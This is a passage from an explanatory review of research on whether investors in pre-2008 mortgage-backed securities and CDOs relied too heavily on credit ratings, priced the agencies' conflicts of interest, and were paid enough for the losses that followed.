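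His regressions also include the coupon at the time of that first trade. It had no clear effect among AAA tranches, and below AAA a higher coupon predicted fewer downgrades, although a higher spread should predict more. But many coupons moved with market rates after the sale, and he didn't subtract a reference rate, so these results are little guide to the spread that the original buyers demanded.

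Implied correlations averaged about 0.9, far above the 0.2 that Coval and colleagues used as the baseline for the bonds in their simulated pools. No sensible investor would have expected thousands of mortgages to default almost in unison, so the figure must also reflect other reasons for low prices that the model leaves out, such as illiquidity. The sample also ends before the worst loans of the boom, so it can't show whether AAA buyers were still paying attention in 2006.

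### Evidence that prices followed ratings too closely

Buyers could pass the same-rating test and still give ratings too much or too little weight. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011) tested for this in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*. They began with the part of a rating that a long list of facts about the bond and its loans couldn't explain. If two tranches looked alike on those facts but one had a higher rating, the difference came from either the agency's own insight or its error.

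Prices responded strongly to this unexplained part of the ratings. If it had mostly reflected the agencies' insight, it should have predicted defaults about as strongly, but it predicted them much less well. Ashcraft and colleagues concluded that prices were more sensitive to ratings than the information in the ratings justified. They called the evidence preliminary. It also comes from a single housing crash, and the agencies' opinions might have been useful on average across the possible outcomes even if they were nearly useless in that one.

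Price reactions to rating changes after the sale provide another way to measure how much investors relied on ratings. Investors who do their own research should learn little from a downgrade, so the price should hardly move. Ammer and Clinton (2004), in *Good News Is No News?*, examined 819 downgrades and 473 upgrades of American asset-backed bonds between 1997 and 2003. For each, they calculated the bond's return in the month of the rating change minus the return on an index of all such bonds.

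Downgraded bonds lost 2.87% on average relative to the index in the month of the downgrade, compared with 1.27% in an earlier study of corporate bonds. Spreads on the fixed-rate ones widened by an average of 159 basis points, but the median was only 19, and almost 40% of downgraded bonds beat the index. The average was high because a minority of bonds fell very sharply, especially those that dropped out of investment grade. Upgrades had no effect on average.

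Prices of asset-backed bonds began to fall before the downgrade. The bonds lost about 1.1% relative to the index over the two preceding months, roughly a quarter of the total decline over the three months. Corporate bond prices had reflected more of the news before a downgrade, so Ammer and Clinton inferred that buyers of asset-backed bonds relied somewhat more on the agencies to learn about credit problems than buyers of corporate bonds did.

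They also compared each bond's yield just before the downgrade with the usual yields for its old and new ratings. For the 201 downgrades they could analyze this way, the bonds yielded 0.18 percentage points more than was normal for the old rating and 1.35 points less than was normal for the new one. So investors had priced in only about 12% of the difference between the two ratings' usual yields before the downgrade.

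An agency may have information that investors lack, so a price drop after a downgrade doesn't prove that investors were wrong to trust ratings. Price reactions to downgrades grew stronger over the period, even though investors were gaining other sources of information. But few of the downgraded bonds resembled the ones that later collapsed. Three-quarters of the 819 downgrades were of bonds backed by credit card debt or factory-built homes, and only 65 involved home equity loans. Other things being equal, prices fell much less for those 65.

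In both studies, ratings may be correlated with some fact that investors saw and researchers didn't, so prices could seem to follow the ratings when they were really following that fact. The best way to separate the two is to find ratings that changed when nothing about the bonds did. This happened in 2010, when Moody's recalibrated its scale for American state and local government bonds. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, found that the new ratings mattered to investors, even apart from any effect of regulation. These weren't mortgage bonds, but the change came after the crisis had damaged the agencies' reputations. If investors responded to a change in ratings alone even then, it is hard to believe that mortgage investors had ignored ratings in 2006.

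### Informative and over-sensitive at the same time

The finding that yields gave buyers more information than ratings did is consistent with the finding that buyers relied too much on ratings, because the same-rating test measures differences within a grade, while over-sensitivity to ratings appears in the differences between grades.

Suppose four bonds cover each combination of rating (AAA or AA) and loan quality (strong or weak). If we ignore the risk premium, the fair spread on each bond is its expected loss, given the best information available at the sale. Moving from AAA to AA adds 2 basis points to the fair spread, and moving from strong loans to weak ones adds 10. Buyers instead charge 15 extra basis points for the lower rating and 4 for the weaker loans, so they give too much weight to the rating and too little to the loans.

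| Bond | Fair spread (bp) | Spread charged (bp) |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, strong loans | 2 | 5 |
| AAA, weak loans | 12 | 9 |
| AA, strong loans | 4 | 20 |
| AA, weak loans | 14 | 24 |

Within each rating, these buyers demand a higher yield on the riskier bond, the one with weak loans, so they pass the same-rating test. Yet they accept a spread of 9 basis points on the AAA bond with weak loans and demand 20 on the AA bond with strong loans, even though the AA bond is three times safer. Ratings account for 93% of the variation in the spreads they charge, but only 4% of the variation in the fair spreads.

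These buyers partially discount the rating, in the sense described earlier. They have some doubts about what it covers, but those doubts affect the price less than half as much as the evidence justified. The same-rating test can detect the 4 basis points. To learn that they should have been 10, a researcher has to include the loan data in the regression alongside the spread and check whether the loan data still predict losses.

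Sellers could profit from this mistake. An issuer that replaced strong loans with weak ones and still got a AAA rating would add 10 basis points of expected loss but pay only 4 basis points more in interest. On $1 billion of AAA bonds, the difference is worth $600,000 a year. Buyers who underreact to loan quality therefore misprice the bonds on offer and give issuers a reason to produce more bad ones, as long as the agencies keep rating them AAA.

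Some of the extra weight investors gave to ratings may have come from capital rules rather than trust in the agencies. Ashcraft and colleagues' comparison could not distinguish a bank that paid more for a AAA security to reduce its capital requirement from a buyer who trusted the rating.

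## Testing whether investors charged for conflicts of interest

If buyers worried that issuers were paying for lenient ratings, they should have worried most about the agencies' best customers. They should have demanded higher yields on tranches from issuers that brought the agencies a lot of business than on equally rated tranches from minor issuers. That gap should have widened when the agencies had the most to lose by being strict. This tests for concern about conflicts more directly than checking whether yields predicted losses, because a buyer can spot a bad pool of loans without considering who paid the agency.

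American yields during the boom fit the prediction, more convincingly for securities rated below AAA than for those rated AAA. Several European results suggest the opposite. Even in the United States, buyers may have been reacting to the large issuers' loans rather than to the issuers' influence over the rating agencies.

### Why an issuer's size should matter

*Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, by He and colleagues, focuses on the size of the issuer. Its data include about 3,500 private American mortgage deals from 2004 to 2006, so an issuer with a tenth of the market sold nearly 120 a year. The average deal was worth about $1.16 billion. At S&P's top fee of 12 basis points, that issuer's deals could bring an agency up to about $164 million a year. The ten largest issuers sold between 55% and 68% of all deals in each year from 2000 to 2006.

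Some evidence suggests that the agencies favored large issuers. A lenient agency lets an issuer sell more of a deal as AAA, and in 2006 the AAA share of the median deal was about 10 percentage points higher for large issuers than for small ones. After adjusting for differences between the deals, He and colleagues estimated the advantage of a 10% market share at only 1.5 to 2 points. This advantage disappeared when they compared each issuer only with itself in other years. They argue that this test understates leniency because an issuer that expects generous ratings will put worse loans into its deals, which should have received a smaller AAA share.

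Efing and Hau (2013), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested for favoritism more directly in Europe. They found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more rating business, even after controlling for many measures of credit risk. The effect was strongest just before the crisis and for deals with the worst collateral. So investors had good reason to suspect favoritism, at least in Europe.

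### The yield equation

To find out whether buyers charged for the risk of favoritism, He and colleagues estimated an equation of this form for tranches sold between 2000 and 2006:

ln(spread) = *b* × share + *g* × share × HOT + other features.

"Share" is the issuer's share of deals sold in the previous year, by number. HOT measures how strong the market was, using the fraction of the whole period's issuance, by value, that came in the year of the sale. It rose from 5% in 2000 to 25% in 2006. The other features include the rating, the tranche's size and expected life, the location of the loans and the issuer's own credit rating. A constant for each year removes the effect of anything that moved all spreads together.

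Because the equation uses the logarithm of the spread, it measures proportional differences. An issuer's size changes the logarithm by share × (*b* + *g* × HOT). For 25,129 AAA tranches, the estimates were *b* = −1.2301 and *g* = 9.8987. An issuer with a 10% share in 2006 therefore differed from one with almost no share by

0.1 × (−1.2301 + 9.8987 × 0.25) = 0.124.

Since *e*^0.124 is 1.13, the large issuer paid a spread about 13% higher. The same sum for 2000, with HOT at 0.05, gives −0.074, which is a spread about 7% lower. Outside the boom, He and colleagues found no significant difference in spreads between large and small issuers.

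They also ran the equation with a constant for each issuer (an issuer fixed effect). This removes permanent differences between issuers, such as Countrywide and Wells Fargo, and tests only whether an issuer's spreads rose as its own market share grew. The table shows the sum for both versions.

| Tranches | Extra spread for a 10% share, 2000 | Extra spread for a 10% share, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | −7% | 13% |
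| AAA, with issuer fixed effects | 5% | 11% |
| Below AAA | −6% | 10% |
| Below AAA, with issuer fixed effects | 6% | 19% |

(For 2006, He and colleagues read the logarithms directly as percentages, which gives about 10% for AAA and 17% below AAA with fixed effects.)

The prediction was that the gap would grow in the boom. For AAA tranches, the estimated increase falls from 20 percentage points to about 6 between the two versions, although the 2006 figure hardly changes. In the fullest version of the equation with fixed effects, the AAA increase is too small to distinguish from zero. Below AAA, the increase falls only from 16 points to 13 and remains statistically significant.

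Fixed effects compare each issuer with itself, which discards most of the variation in size because Countrywide, Lehman Brothers and General Motors' finance arm were among the ten largest issuers in every year. The weaker AAA result could therefore reflect a lack of information in the data. However, HOT takes only seven values, one for each year from 2000 to 2006, and they mostly rise. Anything else that changed over those years and affected large issuers more than small ones could be mistaken for a boom effect.

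### From percentages to basis points

He and colleagues convert the 13% into 19 basis points by multiplying it by 147 basis points, the average spread in their data. That average covers tranches of every rating, including BBB and lower ones with spreads of several hundred basis points.

AAA spreads could be far smaller. The highest-paying AAA tranche in the New Century deal paid 24 basis points over LIBOR, and 13% of that is 3 basis points. For a fixed-rate AAA tranche that paid 100 basis points over Treasuries, 13% would be 13 basis points, though part of the 100 would compensate investors for the risk of early repayment.

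Based on the earlier figures for expected loss, a buyer would add 3 basis points for a 17% chance that a AAA tranche was really a BBB. To add 19, the buyer would have to be certain that it was a BBB, or believe there was a 12% chance that it was a B. The percentage could therefore reflect either mild unease or serious distrust, and for floating-rate AAA tranches it looks more like mild unease.

### What happened to large issuers' bonds

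Later price falls suggest that buyers were right to charge large issuers more. He and colleagues tracked prices from the month after issue to April 2009, or to the last available price if that came earlier. Among tranches sold from 2004 to 2006, the median price fall was 54% for large issuers and 37% for small ones.

Differences in ratings and other features explain some of that gap. After adjusting for them, AAA tranches from an issuer with a 10% share in a year like 2006 fell by about 10 percentage points more than those from a very small issuer, and lower-rated tranches fell by about 11 points more. With issuer fixed effects, the AAA gap drops to 2 points and is indistinguishable from zero, while the gap below AAA grows to 19 points. Both the yields and the price falls therefore support the story more strongly below AAA.

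If buyers had foreseen the price gap between large and small issuers, the spread at issue should explain some of it. Among AAA tranches, adding the spread to the equation without fixed effects cuts the gap from 9.5 points to 6.3. Below AAA, it cuts the gap only from 13.2 to 11.4. AAA buyers had therefore apparently anticipated up to a third of the gap, although they could also have been charging for something correlated with it.

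These prices are less complete than the yields. They come from Bloomberg, which had price histories mainly for larger deals, and the AAA comparison uses only about 3,600 tranches. The prices are also dealers' quotes from a market in crisis, so a fall of 10 points does not mean that 10% of the principal was lost.

### Missing ratings and disagreements

A single published rating can be a sign of rating shopping. In the boom, large issuers sold 22% of their tranches with only one rating, compared with 15% for small issuers. When tranches had several ratings, the ratings disagreed 14% of the time for large issuers and 21% of the time for small issuers. Both differences would be expected if large issuers shopped more.

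Among tranches rated below AAA, He and colleagues found that those with one rating had spreads 7% to 9% higher than those with all three, and those with two ratings had spreads about 4% higher. Taken together, these differences are statistically significant. The estimates for AAA tranches are similar in size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

It was sensible for investors to demand higher yields on tranches with only one rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied CDOs of asset-backed securities and found that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. This result fits the earlier finding that yields predicted losses among single-rated tranches.

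Issuers paid spreads 11% to 12% higher on tranches whose ratings differed between agencies than on tranches with the same average rating and no disagreement. The study has no such test for AAA tranches, because a tranche counted as AAA only if every agency that rated it agreed. Issuers could avoid the higher spread by leaving out the lower rating, which gave them a reason to shop for ratings.

But buyers who trusted both agencies equally might also have charged extra when the agencies disagreed, because each step down in rating adds more to the spread than the last. In the European boom-era sample described earlier, average spreads were 32 basis points for AA, 56 for A and 105 for BBB. Suppose one agency rates a tranche AA and another rates it BBB. A buyer who thinks each is equally likely to be right will want a spread of 68.5 basis points, the average of 32 and 105. That is 22% more than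 the spread on a tranche that both agencies rate A, although the average rating is the same. Most disagreements are smaller than this, so the effect may explain only part of the penalty.

Fabozzi and Vink (2015), in *The information content of three credit ratings*, found a similar penalty in Europe. Issuers paid more on mortgage tranches with three ratings when S&P or Fitch had rated them lower than Moody's had. Buyers apparently treated neither S&P nor Fitch as redundant, even though the two use the same rating approach. This is good evidence that buyers compared the agencies' opinions, but it doesn't show that they suspected any agency's motives.

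### Complex deals

Complexity is another possible sign of an inflated rating, since agencies are more likely to disagree about a complicated deal, which gives the issuer more to gain from shopping for ratings. He and colleagues measured complexity by the number of tranches in the deal. Doubling that number raised spreads on AAA tranches by about 11% but had no clear effect on spreads for lower-rated tranches.

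The risk of early repayment may explain the AAA result. Issuers often added tranches to a deal by dividing the AAA part according to who bore that risk. Some of these tranches would have had to pay investors more even if everybody trusted the rating.

Other researchers found that investors did not charge for complexity. In *Complexity in Structured Finance*, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019) report that a one-standard-deviation increase in a deal's complexity was associated with an 18% increase in defaults on AAA securities, but yields were no higher. In *Complexity and Loan Performance*, Furfine (2014) examined about 40,000 loans in 334 commercial mortgage bond deals and found that loans in the more complex deals did worse, but the price of the securities didn't reflect it. Given these results, the 11% is weak evidence that buyers saw complexity as a warning about the rating.

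### Conflicts among lenders

Like rating agencies, some mortgage lenders had a conflict of interest. A lender that sells a mortgage soon after making it has less reason to check whether the borrower can pay. The danger is smaller when the lender is also the sponsor, the firm that buys the loans and sets up the deal, because the sponsor usually keeps the lowest-ranked claim and takes the first losses.

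Demiroglu and James (2009), in *Works of Friction?*, compared losses in 526 Alt-A deals from 2003 to 2007 according to who had made the loans. The sponsor or its affiliates had made all the loans in 56% of the deals and none in 20%. By August 2009, losses averaged 2.1% of the original pool in the first group and 4.4% in the second. Part of the gap arose because unaffiliated lenders supplied visibly riskier loans. After adjusting for credit scores, loan sizes relative to house values, later house prices and other factors, Demiroglu and James still found losses 0.76 percentage points higher in the unaffiliated deals.

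Buyers could have learned before the crash that deals with more loans from unaffiliated lenders had higher losses. Among 141 deals completed between 2003 and 2005, this pattern was already visible by July 2006, even though losses then averaged only 0.12%.

Yields were higher on deals with more unaffiliated loans. When the sponsor's own share of the loans rose by 41 percentage points, or one standard deviation, the average yield on the deal's bonds fell by about 5 basis points. If the relationship is linear, a deal with no loans from the sponsor would have paid about 12 basis points more than one made up entirely of the sponsor's loans. *How Important is Having Skin in the Game?* (Demiroglu and James, 2012), the published version of the study, also reports lower initial yields when the lender was affiliated with the sponsor or with the servicer, the firm that collects the borrowers' payments.

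The lower average yield on affiliated deals is not clear evidence that investors discounted ratings. The agencies had also noticed the conflict, and let affiliated deals sell a larger share of their bonds as AAA. AAA bonds pay the least, so a larger AAA share lowers a deal's average yield even if buyers look only at the ratings. If BBB bonds pay 107 basis points more than AAA bonds, as in Amato and Remolona's data, moving 1% of a deal from BBB to AAA lowers its average yield by about 1 basis point, and moving 5% would produce the whole effect. Ruling this out would require comparing bonds with the same rating.

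He and colleagues compared AAA tranches with one another and found that these tranches paid about 8% to 11% more when the same firm had made and serviced the loans. They suggest that a separate servicer acts as a check, because it may refuse to take on a pool that looks likely to default. Demiroglu and James instead interpret a link between lender and servicer as a sign that the lender still has something at stake, which would predict lower yields. Both explanations are reasonable. Because researchers could explain either result after the fact, they should be cautious about inferring buyers' motives from the yields.

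### Contrary results from Europe

Fabozzi, Nawas and Vink (2017), in *Exploring rating shopping for european triple a senior structured finance securities*, studied senior European AAA tranches backed by home loans and sold before 2007. Investors demanded a higher yield when a tranche had more ratings, which is the opposite of what one would expect from rating shopping.

There are two usual reasons to expect the reverse. Buyers may fear that a missing rating was a bad one, or they may value the extra information in another rating. Either way, more ratings should lower an issuer's costs, as Fabozzi, Nawas and Vink point out in *Do Multiple Credit Ratings Signal Complexity?*, an earlier version of the study. The result probably differs because issuers chose how many ratings to buy. Fabozzi and colleagues found that features which investors regard as complex helped determine whether a tranche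 had more AAA ratings. An issuer with a complex bond would buy a third rating to reassure buyers, who would still want extra yield for the complexity.

If American issuers also got more ratings for more complex deals, the estimates by He and colleagues would understate the extra yield buyers demanded for a missing rating. Their adjustment for the number of tranches may not fully correct for this. The European result therefore doesn't prove that AAA buyers overlooked ratings shopping, but it does show that the number of ratings alone is a poor measure of how much investors trusted them.

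Issuer size also seems to have had a different effect in Europe. Deku, Kara and Karimov (2021), in *Do investors value frequent issuers in securitization?*, examined initial spreads on 6,132 mortgage-backed securities sold between 1999 and 2018. They found that frequent issuers had "certification value", meaning that buyers took the issuer's record as reassurance about the bonds. This value increased as the credit cycle neared its peak and lending standards loosened, whereas large issuers in the American data paid more at that stage.

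Given the favoritism that Efing and Hau found, this result is awkward for the view that buyers saw through the agencies. It suggests that European buyers became more trusting of regular issuers at about the time when agencies were most generous to their regular customers. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, since an issuer can sell bonds often without bringing much business to any one agency. This study's sample also continues for a decade after the crisis. Still, it shows no sign that buyers charged for the conflict.

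European buyers did look beyond the rating in other ways. Fabozzi and Vink's *Determinants of Primary Market Spreads on U.K. Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities* (2012) found that subordination and loan type affected spreads on new British bonds even after controlling for the rating. Agencies already consider both when they assign a rating, so buyers evidently weren't relying entirely on the agencies' analysis. Their companion study of European bonds backed by assets other than mortgages, *Looking Beyond Credit Ratings* (2012), found that ratings nevertheless played a major role in determining spreads.

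In the American data, too, AAA tranches with thinner cushions paid more. According to He and colleagues, this suggests that the market doubted the integrity of the rating process. That inference goes too far, because a buyer who fully trusted the agency would still prefer the thicker cushion.

### Could the loans explain the extra yield?

In the American data, large issuers' tranches differed from small issuers' in several ways that could justify a higher yield. During the boom they had longer expected lives, averaging 5.4 years compared with 5.0. A larger share of their loans (47.0% compared with 45.2%) came from Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where house prices later fell furthest.

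Neither difference is likely to explain the premium. The equation adjusts for both, and both were wider from 2000 to 2003, when large issuers paid no clear premium. In those years, expected lives were 6.7 and 5.9 years, and the shares of loans from the four states were 44.6% and 41.6%. Because the premium appeared only in the boom, these differences could explain it only if buyers had started to care much more about them. That is conceivable for the four states, where prices had risen fastest, but less so for expected life.

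The issuer's own financial health is a stronger candidate explanation. Lenders and sponsors promised to buy back loans that broke the deal's rules, a promise worth little if the firm went bankrupt. The six largest issuers of 2006 all failed in the crisis. With issuer fixed effects, AAA spreads rose by about 8% when an issuer's own credit rating fell by a full letter, so buyers did care about the issuer's health. He and colleagues adjust for the issuer's rating, but that rating came from the same agencies. A buyer who thought Countrywide was weaker than its rating implied would have demanded a higher yield on its bonds even while trusting the bonds' ratings.

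The most serious rival explanation is that large issuers sold worse loans in ways the data don't capture. The equation omits credit scores, loan sizes relative to house values and the quality of documentation. Buyers could see this information and seem to have used it. *Agency Conflicts and Residential Mortgage Securitization* (2017), a review of the research, concludes that investors demanded higher yields, larger bottom tranches to absorb losses, or both, when loans were poorly documented. He and colleagues themselves believe that lower-quality loans explain the link between an issuer's size and its yields.

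Worse loans should not raise the yield on a AAA tranche if the rating agency has required a large enough cushion against losses. Suppose a small issuer's pool needs a cushion of 16% for its senior tranche to deserve a AAA rating, and a large issuer's weaker pool needs 24%. If the agency requires those amounts, the two tranches are about equally safe. If it accepts 20% from the large issuer, that issuer's tranche is riskier than its rating implies, and a buyer who has studied the loans will demand more yield.

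The buyer in this example has discounted the rating, but we can't tell why the buyer thought it was wrong. The agency might have accepted 20% to keep a valuable customer, or its model might have underestimated how bad the loans were. The right yield is the same either way, so buyers don't need to know which happened if they can analyze the loans. Otherwise, they have to use the issuer's size as a warning.

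He and colleagues conclude that investors priced the risk of inflated ratings for large issuers. The evidence that investors priced in some added risk is fairly strong below AAA, where they demanded extra yield from large issuers and the bonds later performed worse. The evidence that they did so because of the agencies' conflict of interest is mostly timing, since the premium appeared in the years when the conflict was probably at its worst. But large issuers may also have lowered their lending standards fastest in those years.

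A better test would compare bonds from the same issuer rated by different agencies. An issuer might have been one of Moody's largest customers but a minor one for Fitch. If its bonds had higher yields when rated by the agency that depended on it more, and the loan records showed no difference in quality, then worse lending could not explain the gap. Researchers could measure dependence by the business each issuer gave each agency, as Efing and Hau did to detect favoritism in ratings, and use yields to test whether buyers had noticed.

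## Checking whether the extra yield covered the risk

Even if buyers demanded extra yield because they doubted the ratings, they may have demanded too little. Whether the extra yield covered the later losses depends heavily on the kind of bond. AAA bonds backed by subprime loans lost so little that a small extra yield could cover the average loss. AAA bonds backed by Alt-A loans almost certainly lost more than their extra yield covered. Lower-rated mortgage bonds and the AAA tranches of CDOs did far worse.

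### What the bonds lost

No central record existed of what private mortgage bonds had paid, so *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) compiled one from Bloomberg's monthly data on 143,232 securities in 8,615 deals. The table gives the paper's figures for bonds issued up to 2008.

| Rating at issue | Amount issued ($ billion) | Principal lost by December 2013 |
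|---|---|---|
| AAA | 4,402 | 2.2% |
| AA | 264 | 33.1% |
| A | 145 | 38.8% |
| BBB | 102 | 46.9% |
| Below investment grade | 53 | 52.6% |

AAA bonds lost 2.3%, according to the paper's abstract. Ospina and Uhlig say these bonds "did ok", meaning much better than the usual story of the crisis implies. Still, Moody's table of expected losses allows a AAA bond to lose 0.0055% in ten years, so the actual loss was about 400 times what the rating allows. Ospina and Uhlig note that a loss that size would have been more normal for a BBB bond.

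Losses also varied widely around the average. About three-quarters of AAA bonds lost little or nothing, so the rest lost roughly 9% on average.

Although subprime loans got most of the blame for the crisis, the AAA bonds they backed lost only 0.4%, compared with 1.3% for AAA bonds backed by prime jumbo loans and 6.5% for those backed by Alt-A loans. The subprime and Alt-A pools did about equally badly, with losses across all ratings of 10.0% for subprime bonds and 10.9% for Alt-A bonds. Subprime AAA bonds lost less than Alt-A ones mainly because they had a larger cushion beneath them to absorb losses. According to Ashcraft and colleagues, the average subprime deal was 82.4% AAA, which left a cushion of 17.6%, while the average Alt-A deal was 93.1% AAA, which left 6.9%. The lower subprime tranches took the losses, and those rated investment grade but below AAA lost 51.4%.

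Some of these bonds were still outstanding at the end of 2013, so the final losses will be higher. (The abstract on Ospina and Uhlig's SSRN page, which they last revised in June 2026, still stops at 2013.) Ospina and Uhlig expected the increase to be modest, partly because lower-rated bonds still gave the AAA bonds a cushion of $341 billion. But that figure is almost the same as the lower-rated bonds' original value minus their losses, so it probably includes bonds that borrowers had already paid off. Spare protection in one deal also can't help AAA holders in another. Market prices are a better guide to later losses. In December 2013, investment-grade private mortgage bonds mostly traded above 90% of face value, so investors were not expecting another wave of huge losses.

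### The yield needed to break even

Multiplying a bond's annual spread by its average life gives the total spread earned per dollar invested, so the spread needed to cover a loss is

break-even spread = loss ÷ average life.

The mortgage tranches in He and colleagues' data had an average life of 5.6 years. A 2.3% loss over that period comes to 0.41% a year, so the average AAA buyer needed 41 basis points of extra yield just to cover the loss of principal. The table shows the same calculation for each kind of loan and for the worst years of issue.

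| Loans behind the AAA bonds | Loss, all years | Break-even (bp a year) | Loss, issued 2006–2008 | Break-even (bp a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3% | 41 | 4.8% | 86 |
| Prime jumbo | 1.3% | 23 | 2.6% | 46 |
| Alt-A | 6.5% | 116 | 9.5% | 170 |
| Subprime | 0.42% | 8 | 0.68% | 12 |

The AAA tranches of the New Century subprime deal paid between 7 and 24 basis points over LIBOR. The highest spread was twice what a buyer needed to cover the average loss on subprime AAA bonds from 2006 to 2008, while the lowest was slightly less than needed. A buyer of Alt-A bonds from the same years needed 170 basis points to cover the average loss, about six times the average spread on European AAA bonds backed by home loans in Firla-Cuchra's sample.

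These break-even figures are approximate. They use one average life for every kind of bond, but bonds may have lasted longer than planned once homeowners couldn't refinance, which would have given holders more interest to offset the losses. They also don't account for most of the interest arriving before most of the losses, which helped the buyer too. But a spread has to compensate for illiquidity, early repayment and recession risk as well as losses, so breaking even on principal isn't enough to show that the spread was adequate.

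Below AAA, the extra yield fell far short of covering the risk. With the same average life, AA bonds needed to pay about 590 basis points a year and BBB bonds about 840. In the New Century deal, the AA tranches paid 30 to 32 basis points and the BBB tranches 90 to 205. A buyer who moved down from the highest-paying AAA tranche to an AA tranche took on much more risk for 6 to 8 extra basis points.

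Yet the evidence of discounting is strongest in this part of the market. Buyers could tell better bonds from worse ones, but they underestimated how badly even the better ones would perform.

The premium on large issuers' AAA tranches also looks small. He et al. put it at 19 basis points in 2006, worth about 1.1 points per $100 of face value over 5.6 years. On a floating-rate tranche that paid only 24 basis points, the premium was nearer 3 basis points, or less than 0.2 points over the bond's life. By April 2009, large issuers' AAA tranches had fallen in price by about 10 points more than small issuers'.

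The comparison is rough, though, because the 19 basis points come from an average for all ratings and the 10 points come from prices quoted during the crisis. A holder who didn't sell could have recovered most of that loss. If the eventual gap in losses between large and small issuers was only 1 point, a premium of 19 basis points was about right. Ospina and Uhlig don't break down their losses by size of issuer, so we can't check how large that gap was.

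Investors who bought at face value earned a total return of 2.4% to 3.3% a year on AAA bonds, depending on what the remaining principal was worth in 2013. That was 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points more than three-month Treasury bills returned. They lost 6% to 8% a year on AA bonds and 12% to 14% a year on BBB bonds.

Returns are a poor test of whether investors demanded enough extra yield for credit risk, because returns also depend on changes in interest rates. Subprime AAA bonds lost less principal than prime AAA bonds but returned less, at 1.6% to 2.6%. Almost 90% of subprime bonds paid a floating rate, so their interest payments dropped when interest rates fell sharply.

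### Losses on AAA tranches of CDOs

Ospina and Uhlig leave out CDOs, where AAA holders did much worse. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, identified 727 CDOs made from structured bonds, worth $641 billion when issued between 1999 and 2007. They estimated that investors would lose $420 billion, or 65%. About 71% of those losses had happened by March 2011, and they calculated the rest by estimating what the CDOs' remaining assets would fetch.

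Many CDOs had two layers of AAA debt. The senior layer lost 55% on average and the junior layer 80%, and at least half of the junior AAA tranches lost everything. Losses were much higher on CDOs issued in later years.

| Year of issue | Average loss, senior AAA | Average loss, junior AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 13% | 20% |
| 2003 | 16% | 44% |
| 2004 | 26% | 71% |
| 2005 | 44% | 83% |
| 2006 | 67% | 94% |
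| 2007 | 76% | 93% |

Floating-rate AAA tranches paid an average margin of 44 basis points. At that rate, an investor would need 125 years to earn back a 55% loss.

CDOs were so fragile because many of them held thin slices of subprime deals. In CDOs made mainly from BBB bonds, the junior AAA tranche had a cushion of about 25%, close to the 23% that protected an average AAA subprime bond. But the BBB tranches in the CDO were likely to fail together. A loss of about 8% on the mortgages would wipe out a typical BBB tranche. In early 2007, analysts expected subprime deals to lose 3% to 5%. Losses of 1.5 to 2.5 times the forecast would make the CDO worthless, while AAA subprime bonds would lose money only if losses reached five to eight times the forecast.

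Cordell and colleagues found that even among AAA tranches of CDOs, those with higher margins lost more, after adjusting for the year of issue, the cushion against losses and the assets in the CDO. They think some managers bought riskier bonds to pay those margins. Buyers got a little more for the worse tranches, but far too little to cover the risk.

(These losses can't be added to those on the mortgage bonds. They are partly the same losses passed along, and partly the result of derivatives that let many CDOs bet on the same bond. In this way $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets.)

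### Panic prices, final losses and reasonable expectations

So far this section has compared the extra yield with the principal that investors eventually lost. The yield would look far less adequate if compared with the fall in market prices during the crisis. At the end of October 2009, the index of AAA subprime bonds from deals issued in late 2006 stood at 34% of face value, according to Ashcraft and colleagues. No plausible spread could have made up for a fall of 66 points. Yet subprime AAA bonds issued from 2006 to 2008 had lost less than 1% of their principal by 2013. The gap between the price fall and the principal losses is large, even though the index covered only 20 deals and its bonds may have been riskier than average.

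There is other evidence that crisis prices overstated the damage. Ospina and Uhlig cite a study by Stanton and Wallace, who couldn't reconcile the index's AAA prices with any reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults. In *Determinants of Asset Backed Security Prices in Crisis Periods*, Perraudin and Wu (2008) found that risk and liquidity did little to explain why equally rated bonds had different prices in a crisis, and saw signs that the market had lost confidence in the ratings. In *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs*, Beltran, Cordell and Thomas (2013) suggest that CDOs traded below their real value because holders knew more about them than potential buyers, who had to worry about being offered the worst ones.

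Prices during a panic are still the right measure for an investor who might have to sell in a crisis. For example, a bank that funds its bonds with short-term loans can fail long before the bonds pay off. Final losses matter more for an investor who can wait.

But final losses aren't a fair test of judgement either. The crash was one of several things that could have happened, and a sensible buyer in 2006 would have charged for the chance of it, not for the certainty. We can turn the break-even sum around and ask how likely a crash this bad could have been before the spread became too low:

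break-even chance = spread × average life ÷ loss in the crash.

The table assumes that every bond, including the CDOs, has an average life of 5.6 years and loses nothing unless there is a crash. The subprime spreads come from the New Century deal, and the Alt-A row uses that deal's highest AAA margin. The losses are averages for bonds issued from 2006 to 2008, except the CDO losses, which cover only bonds issued in 2006.

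| Bond | Spread (bp) | Loss in the crash | Break-even chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime AAA | 24 | 0.7% | Covered even if certain |
| Alt-A AAA | 24 | 9.5% | 14% |
| Subprime AA | 30–32 | 63% | 3% |
| Subprime A | 35–46 | 77% | 3% |
| Subprime BBB | 90–205 | 87% | 6–13% |
| Senior AAA tranche of a CDO | 44 | 67% | 4% |

An Alt-A buyer who saw a 5% chance of such a crash was charging more than enough to cover expected losses. With the same estimate, the buyer would have been badly underpaid on an AA or A subprime bond, or on a CDO. The break-even probabilities are all on the high side because they count the whole spread as payment for losses.

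Ashcraft and colleagues cite research showing that default models of the time predicted the wave of defaults fairly well when given the actual path of house prices, so the hard part was forecasting that path. Ospina and Uhlig estimate that a bond's losses rose by about half a percent of principal for every extra 1% that house prices fell between 2006 and 2009 in the states where its mortgages were.

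It would be harsh to blame AAA buyers for failing to predict the worst housing bust in generations, but the lower tranches could get into trouble without one. Cordell and colleagues quote a 2005 Lehman Brothers analysis, which found that new BBB subprime bonds were at risk of a downgrade if house-price growth merely slowed to 5%. The bonds' cushions seemed to be sized on the assumption that prices would keep rising by 5% to 8% a year. Anybody who read the analysis had reason to want much more yield on a CDO full of BBB bonds.

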